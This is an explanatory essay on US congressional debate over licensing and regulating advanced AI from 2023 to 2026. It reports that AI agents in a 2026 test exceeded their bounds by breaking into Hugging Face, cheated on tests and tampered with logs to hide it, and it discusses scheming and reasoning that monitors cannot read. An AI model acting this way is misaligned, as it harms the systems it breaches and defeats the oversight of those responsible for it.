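Marcus warned in May that a licensing scheme could keep out "the little players" and achieve nothing else if the burden is so heavy that only big companies can bear it. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. Axios reported that some people in the industry similarly feared that effective rules would lock in the companies then in the lead, including Google and the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft.

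Altman, who spoke just before Marcus, had also warned against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one couldn't. He wanted the rules to apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and to leave start-ups, researchers and open-source developers room to work. Elsewhere in the hearing, he said that very few companies could afford to train the most advanced models, and that a small number would be easier to watch.

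Exempting smaller developers would help a start-up that stays well below the threshold. It would do little for one catching up with OpenAI, because that start-up would need its first licence just as it became a serious competitor. The paperwork would cost little compared with training such a model. Delay could hurt more, and so could an agency that treated the leading companies' safety methods as the standard for everyone. Altman promised to send Kennedy details of OpenAI's tests and offered to recommend people who could administer the rules. The senators needed that sort of help, but a regulator that gets its tests and staff from the biggest company it regulates is likely to be captured by it.

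The framework also lacks the exemption Altman wanted. It would require licences for high-risk uses regardless of how powerful the model is, so a small company selling facial recognition would need one. The conflict-of-interest rules might keep the oversight body honest, but they would not reduce the cost of applying.

OpenAI's interest in the outcome is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Bengio also supported licences, and he had no leading AI company to protect. Altman's enthusiasm did not last, and by May 2025 he was urging Congress to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

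### Where would the threshold be?

Senator Jon Ossoff told Altman that any law would have to define what it regulated and asked him to "take a stab at it". Altman offered two methods. The easier one was to set a limit on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, though the limit would have to change as better algorithms got more out of the same compute. He preferred a list of capabilities, which he thought would be harder to write but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

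The first example was a poor one. Marcus had told the same hearing about a then-unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If that effect was enough to require a licence, models already on the market needed one, but Altman had told Hirono that the scheme was not for them. The biological example was much better, although testers would still have to decide how much help a model could give before it needed a licence.

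A capability threshold also can't be applied before training, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and Altman wanted licences for developing models as well as releasing them. Developers can estimate compute in advance, so the sensible solution is to use both measures. A company planning to exceed a compute limit would have to apply before training, and capability tests would determine what it could release. Some dangerous models would still fall below the compute limit, so the agency would also need the power to review smaller models that performed unexpectedly well.

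Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* noted that a threshold could leave out narrower or weaker systems, including some that make decisions about people. The framework addresses this by covering high-risk uses separately, but it gives only one example each of "sophisticated" and "high-risk" and defines neither term. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that licensing would first require defining its key elements. Altman conceded in his June answers that how to define the most capable models was still an open question.

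### Who would staff and pay for the agency?

Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, made this objection himself in May. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise. He said he could think of five failures for every regulatory success.

Montgomery also worried that waiting for a new agency would delay action on harms that were already happening. Existing regulators could start at once, but she agreed with Senator Chris Coons that they lacked resources and many of the legal powers they needed. IBM's plan therefore also needed more money from Congress, spread over many agencies that would each have to hire people who understood AI. Marcus preferred a single agency working full-time on AI, because there were so many risks and the technology was moving so fast.

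Marcus had the better argument on expertise. Few people in 2023 could test a leading model for dangerous capabilities, and a dozen agencies competing for them would have made the shortage worse. Montgomery was right about timing, since Congress can take years to set up an agency. Congress could have done both, as she accepted in her answer to Booker.

Funding is the easier problem. A licensing body could charge applicants, as the FDA does with drug companies, and the developers of the largest models could afford the fees. But the body would then depend partly on the industry for its income, which is awkward for anyone already worried about regulatory capture. In July Blumenthal said that the agency's name mattered less than its enforcement power and "the resources invested in it". The framework he published six weeks later gave the new body many duties, from auditing developers to tracking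 AI's effects on employment, but did not mention a budget.

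## Testimony and proposals from 2024 to 2026

A year after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, Congress had not enacted it. On 17 September 2024 their subcommittee heard from four people who had worked for or helped run leading AI companies, and who had less reason than Sam Altman to praise those companies. Hawley said that executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a "very significant financial interest" in what they were saying, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript.

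### What the former insiders said

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on a team researching how people could understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. He told the senators that OpenAI had pioneered some kinds of testing for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized speed of deployment over rigor". He said that for long periods, he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He also said that his old team no longer existed, and that its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

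Saunders also said that o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, was the first to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He had left the company seven months before o1 came out, so this part of his testimony was not first-hand, unlike his account of the security holes.

He asked for outside testing before and after release, with the results shared, and for the independent oversight body in the framework. He also wanted a clear point of contact in government for employees with concerns, and legal protection for those who used it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and skimping on safety tests broke no federal law.

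Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman. She criticized the companies' argument that the science of AI was too immature for regulation. In her paraphrase, the companies were admitting that they couldn't tell when their systems would become smarter than people or how to keep them from causing massive harm, and were asking the public to trust them anyway. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no rules at all, but it is less useful for choosing the rules, since an agency would be working with the same immature science.

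Toner's own proposals were modest: transparency requirements, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical experts in government, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. None of them would make developers wait for the government's permission, as Altman's 2023 plan would have.

David Evan Harris, who had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta, called the Blumenthal–Hawley framework "promising" and hoped it would become law. The fourth witness, Margaret Mitchell, was a former Google researcher who had pioneered model cards, documents in which developers describe what a model is for and how well it works. She was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but testified in a personal capacity.

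Blumenthal complained at the hearing that technology companies always say they favour regulation, "just not that regulation". Eight months later, Altman likewise supported regulation in general but opposed a particular kind.

### Altman returns to the Senate

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Republicans now controlled the Senate, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had titled the hearing "Winning the AI Race". In his opening remarks Cruz attacked testing requirements and even official guidance on best practices, and said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them.

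Altman said that day that proposals to make developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, Tech Policy Press reported. Senators also asked him about the milder idea of having the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards for AI. "I don't think we need it," he answered. "It can be helpful." He later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

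The other witnesses also wanted light regulation. Su's first advice was for the country to "run faster", and Smith argued that the winner of the race with China would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted most widely. Smith had supported licences for advanced models in September 2023.

Altman asked for licences and safety tests in 2023, and in 2025 he called vetting before release a disaster. His 2023 plan had covered only future models and was meant to spare smaller developers. His 2025 answers can easily be read as a reversal, but on a more generous reading he still accepted some regulation and objected only to rules that were too broad or too slow.

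The timing weakens the generous reading. In 2023, Altman had named help with creating new biological agents as one of two capabilities that should require a licence. According to Saunders, OpenAI had a model moving in that direction by September 2024. The systems Altman had wanted to license were starting to arrive, but he had reversed himself and now opposed checking them in advance. He had also asked for safety standards in 2023, but his answer on federal standards was now closer to indifference.

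He may have changed his mind about the risks, or about what a Republican Congress would tolerate. But the position didn't last, and by September 2026 OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

### Hawley and Blumenthal's later bills

In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal turned parts of their framework into separate bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced that September, came closest to licensing. It would have the Energy Department test the most advanced models for dangers such as loss of human control. A developer that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill was weaker than a licence because developers would have to submit to the tests but would not have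 to pass them before releasing a model.

Hawley also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin on the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems. Under the bill, a person hurt by a chatbot could sue its developer, much as a driver can sue over faulty brakes.

The same month, Hawley chaired a hearing on chatbots and children. Parents testified that their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. In October, he and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The bill made the framework's vague limits on generative AI for children somewhat more specific.

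### The "Rogue AI" hearing

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. Hawley opened an inquiry, and on 9 September he wrote to Altman citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The letter contained 16 questions. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) credited Axios with reporting the inquiry. Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions that week, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

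On 30 September, Hawley chaired the most important of the later hearings, held by a Homeland Security subcommittee. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Altman did not attend and that, according to Hawley, he had declined an invitation. Altman had testified willingly in 2023, but this time senators had to question other people about something his company's systems had actually done.

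Chris Painter gave the fullest account of the break-in. He is president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and had investigated the incident. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Painter called the hack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal.

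Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, complained about how little anyone outside OpenAI had seen. According to Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, there had been several rogue groups of agents, and at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies might never report many such incidents. Two years earlier, Saunders had asked for outside testing with shared results, but OpenAI still decided how much outsiders could see.

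Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, studies what he calls scheming, when a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing its own goals. He recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring, and wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning open to inspection. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people couldn't clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already found one OpenAI model reasoning in language that was not entirely English.

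Hobbhahn's post about his testimony, *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), gave figures for how quickly AI was learning to do AI research. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. This is only one task, and a convenient one because speed is easy to measure, but it is the sort of work that Kokotajlo feared companies would hand over entirely to AI.

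Kokotajlo made the most drastic proposal at the hearing. He said that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He suggested cutting this to something like 10 per cent and using the rest to serve customers and do safety research. To enforce such a limit, the government would have to know how the companies were using their chips, which it could not learn without the transparency he also asked for.

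### Who should pay when an agent does damage?

Hawley had preferred lawsuits to licences in 2023, and the break-in strengthened his case for lawsuits. "If you break it, you pay for it," he said at the hearing. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Hawley wanted product-liability standards for AI developers.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, thought existing laws on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices might already cover some of these cases. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually requires proof that a human intended the act. Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. He would apply it when an AI agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

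If an agent escaped from a test and shut down a town's water pumps, the town would have to show in a negligence case that the developer had failed to take reasonable care, and would probably need experts and the company's internal records. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that the agent caused the damage. Unlike Hawley's version, Ohm's rule has a limit that might well exclude the Hugging Face break-in, since nobody was hurt and a site for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

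The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group sought a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems, but not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

Several senators worried that tighter rules would help China. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Joni Ernst, a Republican. Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that censors the internet so heavily would let AI agents operate unchecked. He was probably right, but that doesn't settle Ernst's point, because China could tightly control its agents at home and still build stronger models as fast as it can.

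### Federal bills and state laws

Almost every serious attempt at a federal AI law since 2025 has faced a dispute over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal them.

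In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill meant to make the trade more attractive. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not pass or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

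The case for preemption is that a model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules for building it would be wasteful. The case against it is that states would give up existing laws for federal ones that may turn out weaker. California already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the draft would probably have suspended that law. It would probably not have affected the suit against OpenAI, because California's computer-access law applies to anyone who breaks into a computer. A three-year limit makes preemption less risky for the states, but three years is a long time in this field; GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model three years before the draft came out.

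Obernolte and Scott Franklin, another Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It too would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that, after the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September.

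Senate negotiators were drafting a stronger bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Under a blocking power, a company can usually go ahead unless the government stops it, whereas licensing would require it to wait for approval. The difference matters a great deal if the agency is short of staff, because licensing would then delay every model, while a blocking power would let some unsafe ones through.

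The AI companies disagreed about the talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was the most supportive, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Ashley Gold, who had covered Altman's first hearing for Axios, was by then writing for Semafor. The split shows that a company's support for "mandatory" rules means little, because a law can require companies to test their models and still let them choose the tests and grade the results.

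House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of a "partnership" with AI companies and played down his own role. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

As of early December, there were no reports that either chamber had passed the FRONTIER Act or the Senate draft. Both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass before then.

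### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned the Senate about biological weapons in person in 2023, but he made his main proposals of 2026 in essays on his own website. The first, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, opened by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow tree that the hobbits try to rouse in *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He thought that tougher rules might be necessary later.

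In September he called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier", but none of them had meaningfully done so yet, as Kokotajlo pointed out to the senators. Politicians were also getting tired of the warnings. That October, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in *Washington's message to AI execs* that AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability" in Washington.

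On 30 November Amodei posted a second outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It called for mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. The power to block training went further than a check before release. It would matter most for a model that could do damage while its developer was still testing it, as OpenAI's agents had done in July.

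Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the danger Hawley had raised in 2023. VandeHei and Allen (2026) included the charge in their Axios column, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, but disagreed with it. They thought the companies didn't trust themselves or each other to control what they were building. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted the column and added that perhaps the companies just wanted to block new competitors.

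Sacks's charge fits some parts of the outline better than others. Anthropic had already adopted some of the measures voluntarily, as Terry noted, so making them compulsory would burden it less than a rival starting from nothing. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for the waiting period, which would fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give everyone behind them two or three months to catch up.

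Two months before Sacks spoke, Kokotajlo had suggested to the Senate a way to tell whether the companies were really slowing down. If they were, he said, their progress towards automating AI research would slow too, and outsiders would be able to see it in the trend. This test requires honest figures from the companies, and it can't help Congress decide whether to pass the law in the first place.

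Amodei set out his plan in an essay, so no senator could ask him who would decide that a training run was too risky, or on what evidence. Senators may soon get the chance. The senator due to take over the Homeland Security Committee plans to hold hearings on AI, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*. The plan follows a test in which government investigators got the four most-used AI platforms to map out a terrorist attack in the United States.
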